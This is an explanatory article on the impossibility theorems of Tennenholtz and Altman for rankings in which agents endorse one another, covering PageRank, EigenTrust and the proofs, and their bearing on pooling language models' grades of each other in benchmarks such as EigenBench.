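# Impossibility Theorems for Peer-Endorsement Rankings and AI Models That Grade One Another

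## What is a ranking in which the ranked do the ranking?

A peer-endorsement ranking orders a group of agents using only their endorsements of one another. Search engines rank web pages this way by the links between them, and online marketplaces rank traders by the ratings they give each other. In the 2000s the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, at first alone and later with Alon Altman, proved that no rule can produce such a ranking for every pattern of endorsements and also meet a handful of conditions that seem hard to reject. AI researchers now have language models grade each other's answers, and they pool the grades into rankings that some of them call trust scores. The theorems predate this practice but bear on it.

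A judge is an agent that grades or endorses others, and a candidate is an agent that others grade. An endorsement graph has a dot for every agent and an arrow from each judge to each agent it endorses. A ranking rule is a function that turns every such graph into one ranking, with ties allowed. *Reputation Systems* (Tennenholtz, 2012), first presented at a conference in 2004, uses this setup but does not allow agents to endorse themselves.

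The web was the leading example. A page that links to others in effect declares those pages important. Altman and Tennenholtz (2008), in *Axiomatic Foundations for Ranking Systems*, treated a page's links as a two-level ballot that ranks every page it links to above every page it does not. The other stock example was the auction site eBay, where buyers and sellers rate each other after a sale, so every rating comes from someone who also has a reputation.

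### Arrow's theorem and the way round it

Economists already had a famous impossibility theorem about pooling opinions, and it is the natural one to reach for here. Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 which procedures can combine several people's rankings of the same alternatives into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form. In plain terms:

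- The procedure accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always returns a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences prevail whatever the others think.
- The collective order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x against y. This is Arrow's independence.

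With three or more alternatives, Arrow proved, no procedure meets all five.

Majority voting can fail to produce a ranking even with three judges and three candidates. If one judge ranks the candidates A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, then a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. Although each judge's ranking is consistent, the majority preferences form a cycle, so no candidate comes first.

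Some procedures never produce a circle but have other flaws. The Borda count gives points for position. With four candidates, a judge's first choice gets four points, the second three, the third two, and the last one. Suppose one judge ranks the candidates A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first judge now moves B from second place to last, B falls to 9 points and A takes the lead, although all three judges still order A and B as before. This violates Arrow's independence condition, and it means a judge can cheat by ranking a favorite's strongest rival last.

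Yes-or-no endorsements avoid this problem. Suppose each judge either approves a candidate or doesn't, and we compare x with y. A judge who approves both or neither expresses no preference between them and adds equally to both totals. The majority's margin for x over y is therefore x's approvals minus y's approvals. This means majority comparisons always agree with the totals, so they can't form a cycle. If the three judges above had approved only their favourites, each candidate would have one approval; if they had approved their top two, each would have two. Either way, the result is a three-way tie, which is still a ranking.

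Maniquet and Mongin (2014), in *Approval voting and Arrow's impossibility theorem*, proved that on two-level ballots, counting approvals meets all of Arrow's remaining conditions, and that it is the only rule that satisfies Arrow's independence, treats all voters alike, and respects both unanimous preference and unanimous indifference. This no longer holds if the collective verdict must also have only two levels, such as pass and fail. For example, if one judge approves only x, another approves only z, and whoever has the most approvals passes, then x and z pass and y fails. If the first judge now approves z too, only z passes and x fails along with y, though neither judge has changed position on x against y. A ranking rule avoids this problem because it can use as many levels as it needs.

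Altman and Tennenholtz limited their ballots to two levels to avoid Arrow's theorem. If they had let agents submit full rankings, the theorem would have implied an impossibility from which they would have learned nothing about peer ranking. With yes-or-no ballots, any impossibility had to come from the fact that the voters and the alternatives are the same agents.

In Arrow's framework, the voters are separate from the alternatives they rank, and a ballot carries no information about any other voter. When peers rank one another, an endorsement of b is also a reason to give b's own endorsements more weight, so a vote for b may help whomever b votes for. Independence is commonly taken to mean that adding an alternative should not change the order of the existing ones. Tennenholtz argued that this should fail among peers, because a new agent also votes, and its endorsement is a good reason for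 an existing agent to move up. Peer ranking needed its own theory because Arrow's theorem does not cover yes-or-no ballots and his framework does not account for the standing of the voters.

### Counting endorsements and weighting them

One of the two basic ways to pool endorsements is approval voting, which ranks agents by how many endorsements they have. eBay's early reputation system was similar. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina) describes a trader's reputation there as the sum of the ratings received over the previous six months. Both systems give everyone's rating the same weight.

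The alternative is to weight each endorsement by the endorser's own standing. PageRank, the method behind Google's early search engine, does this by modeling a surfer who starts on a random page. At each step, the surfer jumps to a random page with fixed probability d, and otherwise follows one of the current page's links, each with equal probability. Pages where the surfer spends more time rank higher. Each page passes on its own score divided by the number of links it gives, so a link from a page that links to everything adds little. A page's score is d plus (1 − d) times the sum of what the pages linking to it pass on.

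Kamvar and colleagues built EigenTrust for file-sharing networks, where malicious users were flooding the system with fake files. Each user, or peer, rates its downloads from every other as good or bad. The algorithm subtracts bad from good, replaces any negative total with zero, and divides by the sum so that each peer has exactly one unit of trust to hand out. Without that last step a malicious peer could simply award its friends enormous numbers. The result is a trust matrix, a table whose row i shows how judge i divides its unit. An agent's score is then the sum of the trust it receives, each portion multiplied by the giver's own score:

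t_j = Σ_i t_i C_ij

where t_i is the score of agent i and C_ij is the share of i's trust that goes to j. The definition looks circular, since the scores appear on both sides. In practice one starts with equal scores, applies the formula, feeds the results back in and repeats until they stop moving, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 peers. Mathematicians call the solution an eigenvector of the table, hence the name. The justification is an assumption about people: a peer that shares genuine files will probably also give truthful ratings of everyone else. Where that assumption fails, so does the case for the weights.

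The smallest example where the two methods give different rankings is a chain in which agent a endorses b, b endorses c, and there are no other endorsements. Under counting, b and c tie with one endorsement each, and a has none. Altman and Tennenholtz thought c should come first. Its endorser, b, is better than b's endorser, a, because only b has been endorsed.

Weighting delivers that answer, with a wrinkle. Agent c endorses nobody, so its row of the trust matrix is empty and something has to go there. Kamvar and colleagues fill such rows with a default distribution. Let the default be an equal share for all three agents, c included. The scores must then satisfy

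t_a = t_c/3,  t_b = t_a + t_c/3,  t_c = t_b + t_c/3

and if they are to add up to 1, the only solution is 1/6 for a, 1/3 for b and 1/2 for c. So c is first. The wrinkle is that the default matters: had c's unit gone only to a and b, then b and c would have tied at 2/5 each. The intuition about the chain is firmer than any particular formula for it.

In larger graphs, weighting can break ties and also reverse the order that counting gives. Altman and Tennenholtz give an example with six agents in which c has two endorsements and f has one, so counting puts c above f. PageRank, with d set to 0.2, gives c a score of 0.52 and f a score of 1.61, because nobody endorses c's endorsers, while f's endorser is the top-ranked agent in the graph.

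Tennenholtz used the same chain to point out that complaints work differently from the praise discussed so far. If the arrows mean that a complains about b and b complains about c, then a ranks first because nobody has complained about it, b ranks last because a, the most reliable agent, has complained about it, and c ranks in the middle because its only accuser, b, is discredited.

### Language models as judges

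A large language model (LLM) acts as a judge when someone gives it a question, one or more answers and instructions for assessing them, and treats its reply as a grade. The grade may be a score, an ordering of several answers or a choice between two. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". An early and influential test, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), compared models' verdicts with the preferences of 58 experts and thousands of members of the public. It found that strong models agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. The practice was routine by 2026, when *Vibe Coding on Trial* described single-judge setups as common on public leaderboards and in companies' internal evaluations.

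The theorems depend on who judges whom. In the simplest arrangement, a single judge ranks the contestants and is not one of them. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which tested language models on a graduate economics exam, comes close to this. xAI's Grok 4.3 marked the answers, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro re-marked a sample as a check, and neither model was a contestant. A single judge is a dictator in Arrow's sense, but that isn't a problem here because there are no other judgments to combine or overrule.

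The judge can also be a panel whose members are not themselves in the ranking. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) found that a panel of several smaller models outperformed one large judge at less than a seventh of the cost. Panels usually have three or more judges, and they take a majority vote on yes-or-no questions and an average for scores (*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses*, 2026). *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses a larger panel of nine models from seven families. The committees in *Vibe Coding on Trial* accept a piece of database code only if every member does.

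A panel whose members are not themselves ranked fits Arrow's original setting, in which voters and alternatives are separate. Arrow's theorem applies if the members submit full rankings, but counting approvals avoids its impossibility result if they only approve or reject alternatives. The peer-ranking theorems fit such a panel poorly. One could add the panel members to an endorsement graph, but a ranking rule would then have to rank them too, and approval voting would put them at the bottom because nobody was asked to endorse them.

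In real evaluations, a judge may also be one of the candidates. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compared seven models for a chatbot that answers students' questions about policies, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 both as the judge and as one of the seven. GPT-5.4 ranked itself first. Two judges added later from outside the pool, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 397B, also ranked it first. With GPT-5.4's own entry excluded, its ordering of the other six had a rank correlation of 0.943 with Gemini's and 0.886 with Qwen's, where 1 would mean identical orders. This agreement is reassuring about the result, but the design still raises the peer-ranking problem. As in the chain from a to b to c, the outside judges endorse GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 grades the other six, and someone has to decide whether the endorsement should give its grades more weight.

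In full peer grading, every candidate is also a judge. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) uses models that "serve as both candidates and judges" and weights their verdicts with EigenTrust. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), each model ranks all the answers, including its own. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), twelve models grade one another. The paper describes the result as a directed graph and leaves each model's grade for itself out of the ranking. Only full peer grading has the structure that Tennenholtz and Altman studied, in which every ranked agent also helps rank the others. Their agents could only endorse or stay silent, however, while these models give scores, complete orderings and pairwise verdicts.

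## What do the impossibility theorems prove?

Both impossibility theorems rely on transitivity, a postulate that captures the intuition that c should rank first in a chain where a endorses b and b endorses c. Tennenholtz proved in 2004 that no ranking rule for all endorsement graphs can satisfy both transitivity and the requirement that every preference have a visible reason. Altman and Tennenholtz proved in 2008 that no such rule can satisfy both transitivity and a certain kind of consistency.

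### The 2004 theorem

Tennenholtz used three postulates. Generality is the least controversial: the rule must give a ranking for every possible endorsement graph.

Transitivity means that an agent with more endorsers, or higher-ranked ones, ranks higher. To make this exact one has to say when one group of endorsers is better than another, and groups can differ in both size and rank. Tennenholtz pairs them off. Take two agents x and y, and match each endorser of x with a different endorser of y who ranks at least as high. If that is possible, and if at least one of y's endorsers ranks strictly above its partner or y has endorsers left over, then y must rank above x. If the two groups pair off exactly, equal against equal, x and y tie. (The 2004 postulate states only the strict part. The proof uses the tie as well, and the 2008 paper writes it into the definition.)

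This definition uses the ranks that the rule itself assigns. We can therefore check whether a finished ranking is transitive, but the definition does not give a method for finding one that is.

Transitivity also leaves many pairs undecided. If x has one important endorser and y has two unimportant ones, no pairing works in either direction, so transitivity allows any order. Weak monotonicity is meant to restrict the order in such cases. If transitivity does not require v to rank above w, then v may do so only if some endorser of v outranks some endorser of w. In the example, x may rank above y or tie with it, but y may not rank above x, because neither of y's endorsers outranks x's.

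The proof needs only four agents. Let a endorse b, b endorse c, c endorse a, and d endorse a. Agent a then has two endorsers, c and d. Agent b is endorsed only by a, agent c is endorsed only by b, and agent d has no endorsers.

1. Everyone except d has an endorser, so transitivity puts d last.
2. Transitivity also puts a above b. Suppose it didn't, so that b ranked at least as high as a. Then c's endorser would rank at least as high as b's endorser, and c would rank at least as high as b. That would make c at least as high as a. But c endorses a, while b's only endorser is a itself, so a would have an endorser at least as good as b's, plus d. Transitivity would then put a above b after all.
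3. Since a ranks above b, c's endorser (b) is worse than b's endorser (a), so b ranks above c.

The only order left is a, b, c, d. Agent a's endorsers are c and d, the bottom two, and agent c's only endorser is b, in second place. Comparing these endorsers directly doesn't put a above c, because a has two weak endorsers and c has one stronger one. Transitivity puts a above c only by way of b. Weak monotonicity therefore requires some endorser of a to outrank b, and neither does. No ranking of this graph passes both tests, which proves the theorem.

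Any two of the three postulates are compatible. Without generality, a rule can leave graphs like this one unranked. Without transitivity, it can tie all agents in every graph, which satisfies weak monotonicity because no agent ever ranks above another. Neither rule is much use. The interesting case is dropping weak monotonicity, and Tennenholtz gave an algorithm that satisfies the other two postulates.

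The algorithm first ranks agents by their number of endorsements. If one of two tied agents has better endorsers according to the current ranking, the algorithm moves that agent above the other. Any agents in the same tie with equally good endorsers move up with it. The new ranking may allow other ties to be split, so the algorithm repeats this step until no more ties can be split. In the four-agent graph, counting endorsements puts a first, b and c in a tie, and d last. Agent b's endorser is a and c's is b, so b moves above c, and the final ranking is a, b, c, d.

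The algorithm always stops because each round only splits ties and never reverses an order already settled, so the number of rounds grows at most in proportion to the number of agents. If x's endorsers are better than y's at some stage, later rounds can't change that. The drawback is that the number of endorsers always takes priority over their rank. An agent with two endorsers, neither of whom is endorsed by anyone, ranks above an agent whose only endorser is at the very top. In the six-agent example where PageRank reversed the order given by counting, this algorithm keeps that order.

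### Complaints, connected graphs and large crowds

The theorem also holds when the arrows represent complaints. Transitivity then requires an agent with more complainers, or more reliable ones, to rank lower, and weak monotonicity changes in the same way. Tennenholtz's example again has four agents. Agent a complains about b and c, b about c, c about d, and d about a. The only transitive order, from highest to lowest, is d, b, a, c. Agent c ranks below a, even though c's complainers, a and b, are both less reliable than d, the only agent who complains about a. The ranking therefore lacks the justification that weak monotonicity requires. The impossibility also holds when agents can both praise and complain about one another.

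Researchers with a practical interest in page ranking suggested two ways to weaken the postulates. One was to consider only strongly connected graphs, in which you can get from any agent to any other by following arrows. Methods like PageRank behave best on these graphs. The four-agent graph of endorsements isn't strongly connected, since no arrow leads to d.

The other suggestion concerned weak monotonicity, which implies that a hundred endorsers can never lift one agent above another whose only endorser outranks them all. That is hard to defend, and Tennenholtz granted that it might be a reason to drop the postulate. A softer version applies only when the favored agent has at most one more endorser than its rival, so a large crowd of endorsers may win.

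The theorem still holds when both changes are made at once. If we treat the five complaints in the last example as endorsements, the graph is strongly connected, because a path runs from a to b to c to d and back to a. Transitivity forces the order c, d, a, b. Agent c's two endorsers, a and b, both rank below d, the only endorser of a. Yet c ranks above a with only one more endorser.

The remaining dispute is whether two endorsers may outweigh one better endorser. Approval voting and the refinement algorithm both allow this. Someone who finds that acceptable has no reason to accept weak monotonicity, even in its mildest form, so the 2004 theorem is no obstacle for them. Its author, Tennenholtz, came to a similar view. *On the Axiomatic Foundations of Ranking Systems*, his conference paper with Altman that first stated the later theorem, describes the 2004 postulates as "very strong requirements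 which naturally lead to an impossibility result".

### Transitivity and ranked independence

The 2008 theorem replaces weak monotonicity with a postulate that takes no side between numbers and quality. It also asks for less transitivity.

Altman and Tennenholtz weakened transitivity because PageRank violates Tennenholtz's definition, which they call strong transitivity. Suppose Yahoo and Microsoft rank equally, but Yahoo links to many more pages. PageRank divides a page's score among its links, so a link from Yahoo is worth less. A page whose only link comes from Yahoo therefore ranks below a page whose only link comes from Microsoft, although strong transitivity requires them to tie. Weak transitivity applies the same test but matches two endorsers only if they give the same number of endorsements, so it does not determine how these two pages rank.

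PageRank meets this weaker postulate. Suppose each endorser of x can be paired with a different endorser of y that has at least as high a score and the same number of outgoing links. Each of y's paired endorsers then passes on at least as much score as its counterpart, so y's score is at least as large as x's. It is strictly larger if any of y's paired endorsers has a higher score than its counterpart, or if y has an endorser left unpaired.

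Under the other postulate, ranked independence, the order of two agents depends only on how their endorsers rank relative to one another. The endorsers' identities and the size of any gaps between them don't matter. Suppose x has two endorsers who tie, and y has one endorser who outranks them both. A rule may put x first, put y first or declare a tie, but it must make the same choice for every pair of agents in this position, in this graph and in all others.

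Suppose a and b endorse c, f endorses d, c and d endorse e, and e endorses f. Suppose also that a ranking places e and f jointly first, c and d jointly next, and a and b last. This ranking fails because it treats the same kind of comparison differently. In each of the pairs c and d, e and f, and c and f, the first member has two endorsers who rank below the second member's only endorser. The ranking ties the first two pairs but places f above c.

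Altman and Tennenholtz write such comparisons as pairs of lists. The case just described is ((1,1), (2)). One agent has two endorsers at level 1 and the other has one endorser at level 2, where a higher number means a higher rank. Only the order of the numbers matters, so ((3,3), (7)) would describe the same case. A rule that satisfies ranked independence amounts to a table with one fixed verdict for each pair of lists.

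Approval voting satisfies the postulate because its result depends only on the lengths of the lists. The rule that always declares a tie also satisfies it. The postulate differs from Arrow's independence condition, under which the result can depend on which judges favor which candidate but not on how the judges themselves rank.

### The proof of the 2008 theorem

The theorem is that no rule defined on all endorsement graphs satisfies both weak transitivity and ranked independence. The proof uses two graphs, each with five agents called a₁, a₂, b, c and d. The table lists who endorses whom.

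| Agent | Its endorsers in the first graph | Its endorsers in the second graph |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | b, c | b, c |
| a₂ | b, c | b, c |
| b | a₁, a₂ | a₁, a₂ |
| c | nobody | a₁, a₂, d |
| d | a₁, a₂ | nobody |

Agents a₁, a₂, b and c each give two endorsements in both graphs, so weak transitivity allows any of them to be compared. a₁ and a₂ always have the same endorsers, so they tie.

In the first graph, c has no endorsers and ranks below a₁, a₂ and b. The endorsers of b are a₁ and a₂, and the endorsers of a₁ are b and c. Suppose b did not rank above a₁. Then b would rank no higher than a₁ and a₂, and c would rank strictly lower than both. So b would have better endorsers than a₁, and transitivity would put b above a₁, which contradicts the assumption. The order must be b, then a₁ and a₂, then c.

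In the second graph, c has both of b's endorsers plus d, so c ranks above b. Suppose a₁ did not rank above b. Then a₁'s endorsers, b and c, would rank at least as high as b's endorsers, a₁ and a₂, and c would rank strictly higher. That would put a₁ above b, which is a contradiction. Now suppose c did not rank above a₁. Then c's endorsers a₁ and a₂ would rank at least as high as a₁'s endorsers, b and c, and c would also have d as an endorser. That would put c above a₁, again a contradiction. The order must be c, then a₁ and a₂, then b.

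In both graphs, a₁ has one endorser at the bottom and one at the top, while b has the same two endorsers in the middle. The only change is that a₁'s bottom endorser is c and its top endorser is b in the first graph, and the reverse in the second. Both graphs therefore present the case ((1,3), (2,2)), and ranked independence requires a₁ and b to be ranked the same way in each. But transitivity puts b above a₁ in the first graph and a₁ above b in the second.

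The same pair of graphs shows that weak transitivity also conflicts with Arrow's independence. Agents a₁ and b each have the same endorsers in both graphs, so no judge has changed how it compares them, yet their order in the ranking reverses.

Because PageRank meets weak transitivity, it must break ranked independence, and the two graphs show how. With a 20% chance of a random jump, the scores in the first graph are 0.62 for b, 0.53 for a₁ and a₂, and 0.20 for c. Agent c is so far behind that the scores of a₁'s two endorsers total only 0.82, against 1.06 for b's. In the second graph the scores are 1.30 for c, 1.18 for a₁ and a₂, and 1.14 for b. Here a₁'s weaker endorser is only slightly behind b's endorsers and its stronger one is well ahead of them, so a₁'s endorsers total 2.44, against 2.36 for b's. An average grade of the two endorsers would also come out differently in the two graphs.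 Ranked independence forbids a rule to use the size of these gaps. The most natural objection is that a rule can reasonably take into account that one endorser is very bad and the other only a little good.

The refinement algorithm doesn't use scores, but it also breaks ranked independence here. It first ranks agents by their number of endorsements. In both graphs, a₁ and b have two each. Agent c has none in the first graph, which places it below them, and three in the second, which places it above them. So the first round of comparisons favors b in one graph and a₁ in the other.

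### Which groups of agents escape

Altman and Tennenholtz considered several natural restrictions on the graphs, and only a limit to very few agents avoids the impossibility. The theorem therefore doesn't depend on odd graphs that never come up in practice.

With three agents or fewer, the refinement algorithm satisfies both strong transitivity and ranked independence. Either transitivity or the number of endorsements settles every comparison that can arise, and an agent with one weak and one strong endorser is never compared with an agent that has two middling ones.

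Strong transitivity and ranked independence already conflict with four agents. The paper suggests deleting d from both graphs. In the second graph, b and c then have the same endorsers, so all the agents can tie and the argument fails. Adding an arrow from b to c fixes it. Agent c then has b as its extra endorser, and the order c, then a₁ and a₂, then b follows as before. The repaired argument requires strong transitivity because b now endorses three agents and c endorses two. The proof for weak transitivity uses all five agents.

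The conflict remains even when each agent must endorse exactly one agent, though the proof then uses three graphs. This restriction removes the question of how to weigh endorsements from agents who give many, so weak and strong transitivity are equivalent.

In one graph, a and b endorse each other, and two agents without endorsers also endorse a. Transitivity puts a above b. If ranked independence holds, then in every graph an agent with three endorsers, two tied at the bottom and one a level up, must rank above an agent whose single endorser outranks all three.

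In another graph, a and b again endorse each other. Agent a's second endorser has no endorsers, and b's second endorser has one. Transitivity puts b above a. Both of b's endorsers rank between a's two endorsers, so an agent with two middle-ranked endorsers must always rank above an agent with one higher-ranked and one lower-ranked endorser.

The last graph, which has fifteen agents, shows that these two verdicts conflict with transitivity. Four of the agents form a loop: a endorses p, p endorses b, b endorses q, and q endorses a. Agent c also endorses a, and agent d also endorses b. The other nine agents give c three low-ranked endorsers and d four, so d ranks above c. Transitivity then puts b above a. If a ranked at least as high as b, p would rank at least as high as q, because a endorses p and b endorses q. But then b's endorsers (p and d) would be better than a's (q and c), so b would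 have to rank above a, which is a contradiction. Since b ranks above a, q ranks above p.

The verdict from the earlier graph about three low-ranked endorsers now puts c above q, whose only endorser is b. The four relevant endorsers, from lowest to highest, are p, q, c and d. Agent a is endorsed by q and c, and b is endorsed by p and d. By the verdict about middle-ranked endorsers, a must rank above b, which contradicts the order just derived from transitivity.

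All three graphs are two-sided, meaning that the agents form two groups and endorse only members of the other group. The impossibility therefore holds even in a marketplace where buyers rate only sellers and sellers rate only buyers. Each side's standing still depends on the other's. The impossibility also holds if the graph must be strongly connected. Altman and Tennenholtz handle that case by adding to the original pair of graphs an agent that endorses everyone and whom everyone endorses.

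Each theorem shows that no single rule can satisfy the theorem's postulates on every endorsement graph in a class. A particular graph may still have a ranking that satisfies them all. On the three-agent chain, for example, ranking c first, b second and a last satisfies every postulate in this section.

### Keeping ranked independence

A rule that keeps ranked independence has to give up some transitivity. Altman and Tennenholtz found a family of rules that give up only part of it, which they call recursive in-degree. These rules rank agents by their number of endorsers and break ties by looking at each agent's best endorser. If the best endorsers have equally many endorsers themselves, the rule looks at their best endorsers, and so on down the line. In the simplest version, with n agents, each agent gets a value:

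value(x) = (number of x's endorsers + highest value among x's endorsers) / (n + 1)

An agent without endorsers gets zero. With nine agents, the method divides by ten, so the value can be read as a decimal. For example, an agent gets 0.321 if it has three endorsers, the best of them has two, and the best of those has one, whom nobody endorses. Where endorsements run in a loop, the digits can repeat forever. The first digit, the number of direct endorsers, matters most, then the second, and so on. An agent with fewer direct endorsers therefore always ranks below one with more, however well endorsed its endorsers are. Other versions treat some different numbers of endorsers as equal. The values are quick to compute, in time proportional to the number of agents times the number of endorsements.

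The rule violates transitivity on the first of the two five-agent graphs. Agents a₁ and b have two endorsers each. Agent a₁ is endorsed by b and c, and b is endorsed by a₁ and a₂. The formula gives a₁, a₂ and b a score of 0.4 each, so a₁ and b tie. Transitivity requires b to rank higher because c is at the bottom, but an agent's score depends only on its best endorser.

These rules do satisfy a weaker postulate called strong quasi-transitivity. If each endorser of x has a partner among y's endorsers who ranks at least as high, y must rank at least as high as x. But y has to rank strictly higher only when x has at least one endorser and every partner ranks strictly higher than the endorser it is matched with. One better endorser among several, or an extra endorser, no longer forces y above x. The rule that ties everyone also satisfies this postulate, so the postulate alone does little to separate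 good rules from useless ones. The case for recursive in-degree has to rest on how the rule handles ties in practice.

Approval voting gives up transitivity altogether. Altman and Tennenholtz showed that a rule that satisfies ranked independence and two more assumptions must be approval voting. One assumption is positive response, which means that an agent that gains an endorsement then ranks above everyone it was tied with or ahead of. The other can be any one of the following three.

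- Anonymity: if judges swap their lists of endorsements, the ranking stays the same.
- Neutrality: if candidates swap the endorsements they receive, they swap places in the ranking.
- Arrow's independence.

The argument for anonymity starts with any two agents and any pattern of ranks among their endorsers. One can build a graph with this pattern in which each of these endorsers has a twin that neither gives nor receives endorsements. If every endorser swaps its list of endorsements with its twin, the order of the two agents stays the same by anonymity, but their endorsers are now the twins, who are all tied at the bottom. Only the number of endorsers can now affect the order, and by positive response the agent with more endorsers ranks higher. By ranked independence, the same result holds wherever this pattern occurs. Since the pattern was arbitrary, the rule always ranks agents by their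 number of endorsers.

When outside voters choose among candidates, the anonymity assumption means only that no voter has special privileges, but when peers rank one another, it means that an endorsement counts the same whether it comes from the most respected agent or the least. This rules out weighting endorsements by reputation, so anyone who wants such weights will reject the assumption. The result is best read as showing that, once one decides to ignore the judges' standing, exactly one ranking method satisfies positive response and ranked independence.

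### Which postulate to give up

Later authors have mostly blamed independence. The clearest argument comes from truth discovery, the problem of working out which conflicting claims are true without knowing in advance which sources are reliable. Singleton and Booth (2022), in *Towards an axiomatic approach to truth discovery*, give an example with four workers and two images. Workers A and B label the first image differently, and nobody else labels it. They disagree again on the second image, where the other two workers agree with B. It is natural to conclude that B is more reliable and to prefer B's label for the first image too.

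An independence postulate requires the ranking of labels for an image to depend only on the labels submitted for that image, so the first image must remain a tie. Singleton and Booth proved that no method satisfies this kind of independence along with three other postulates. One adapts transitivity by requiring that sources with more believable claims be more trustworthy, and that claims with more trustworthy sources be more believable. The other two are that names don't matter and that a new supporter always helps a claim. Singleton and Booth call independence the undesirable postulate because it discards evidence about who can be trusted. They propose instead that claims may be irrelevant to each other only if no chain of shared sources or subjects connects them.

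This is a strong argument against Arrow's independence for peers but a weaker one against ranked independence, which lets a rule use the judges' order as evidence of their reliability. Ranked independence excludes only the size of the gaps between judges and anything else in the graph that would make a rule decide two similar-looking cases differently. Singleton and Booth did not formalize a version of ranked independence for their setting, but they expected a similar impossibility to hold there.

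Sport raises the same problem, because a win against a strong opponent should count for more than a win against a weak one. Csató (2017), in *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments*, starts from self-consistency, a condition related to transitivity. It requires players with equally good results against equally strong opponents to tie, and a player with better results or stronger opponents to rank higher. Csató proved that self-consistency conflicts with a second condition that seems very mild. If one player ranks above another in each half of a season, and everyone has played equally many matches, the first player should also rank above the second for the whole season.

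A smaller result in the same paper shows why the parts of a tournament can't always be judged separately. Player 1 beats player 4 in the first round. In the second round, player 1 draws with player 2, and player 3 draws with player 4. A method that ignores the players' names and scores each round on its own must treat players 2 and 3 alike in both rounds, because neither played in the first and both drew in the second. Over both rounds together, however, a self-consistent method has to rank player 2 higher, because player 2 drew with the winner of the first-round match and player 3 drew with the loser.

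### Numbers or global comparisons

Altman and Tennenholtz concluded that a transitive ranking rule can't compare two agents by looking only at the order of their endorsers, and must use either numerical calculation or comparisons of order on a global scale. PageRank uses numerical calculation, and its scores in the two five-agent graphs show what the numbers add. The refinement algorithm shows that numerical reputation scores aren't necessary. After an initial count, it uses only order, repeatedly revising the ranking of the whole graph.

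The authors' example of the global approach was a set of postulates for PageRank that they had published in 2005. These compare the rankings of different graphs. One says that if a page adds a link to itself, it may rise but the order of all the other pages stays the same. *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (2020) points out that the postulates actually describe the ranking given by Katz prestige, an older measure that corresponds to PageRank without the random jumps, and that most of them fail for PageRank itself. Without jumps, a page that links to itself gains exactly enough score to make up for dividing it among more links, so its other links pass on as much as before. With jumps, they pass on less, and the pages they point to can fall. The example still serves its purpose, since Katz prestige is a transitive method in the weak sense and the postulates describe it without mentioning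 scores.

In *The Axiomatic Approach to Ranking Systems*, Altman (2007) stated the lesson more bluntly, writing that every reasonable ranking system must either use numerical values or "operate ordinally on a global scale". That is a stronger claim than the theorem supports, unless "reasonable" already means transitive. The same work presents approval voting as a legitimate rule, and approval voting needs only the number of endorsers each agent has. The 2008 paper limits the conclusion to cases where transitivity is required.

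Approval voting, PageRank with random jumps, the refinement algorithm and recursive in-degree each rank every graph, and each fails a different combination of the postulates. Someone who chooses PageRank accepts that a₁ and b can swap places while their endorsers keep the same relative positions. Under approval voting, c only ties with b in the three-agent chain. So the theorems don't show that every ranking of peers is bad, or even that some graphs have no sensible ranking.

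## How are AI models' grades of one another pooled into a ranking?

The form of the grades limits how they can be pooled. EigenBench collects choices between two answers, Agents-as-Peers collects scores, and *LLMs Judge Themselves* collects complete orderings.

All three resemble an earlier system, *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024), in which 20 AI models ranked one another on emotional intelligence. Each model expanded five short scenarios into detailed dilemmas, and all 20 gave advice on all 100 dilemmas. The models then judged each answer against one from a fixed reference model, Qwen-1.5-32B, and marked their preference as slight or strong. A strong preference counted as three wins. A statistical model estimated each AI model's strength from its wins and losses, giving all judges equal weight.

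Comparing every model with a single reference model requires far fewer comparisons, but the choice of reference can bias the ranking. Qwen-1.5-110B came first, ahead of GPT-4o, which then led a large public leaderboard. Zhao and colleagues suspected that Qwen-1.5-110B had an unfair advantage because it was always compared with a smaller model from its own family.

### From pairwise choices to trust scores

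EigenBench measures how well models' behavior fits a set of values, written as a list of criteria called a constitution. The constitution for universal kindness has eight criteria, one of which favors the response that seems "motivated by actual caring rather than performative concern". Most of the prompts are questions from the internet forum r/AskReddit.

Two models answer the same question without knowing the criteria or that anyone will judge them. Without knowing which models wrote the answers, a judge comments on each answer separately. It then picks a winner or declares a tie on each criterion, then again with the answers in the opposite order. If it picks a different winner the second time, EigenBench records a tie.

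The separate comments make the judges more consistent. A judge that only compares pairs may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case it has no ranking of its own. In a test of five small models, GPT-4.1 Nano's choices formed such a cycle in 15% of triples when it commented and decided in one step, and in 5% when it commented on each answer first.

Chang and colleagues then fit a model of preferences to the choices. They assume that judge i sees a certain strength s_ij in candidate j, and that the probability of i preferring j to k is

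s_ij / (s_ij + s_ik + λ_i √(s_ij s_ik))

where λ_i is larger for judges who declare more ties. This is a variant of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate contestants from their wins and losses. If a judge never declares ties and sees twice as much strength in j as in k, it picks j two times out of three. The fitting procedure looks for the strengths that make the recorded choices most probable.

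The strength s_ij is computed from two lists of numbers, one describing the candidate's traits and the other how much the judge cares about each trait. It equals e raised to the sum of the products of matching entries. Because each judge has its own list, judges can interpret the same constitution differently. When Claude 3.5 Haiku impersonated 20 historical figures, the resulting judges spread out along a line from Feynman and Lenin at the secular end to Pope Francis at the religious end. If each list had only one number, judges who cared about the trait could differ only in which direction they preferred and how strongly.

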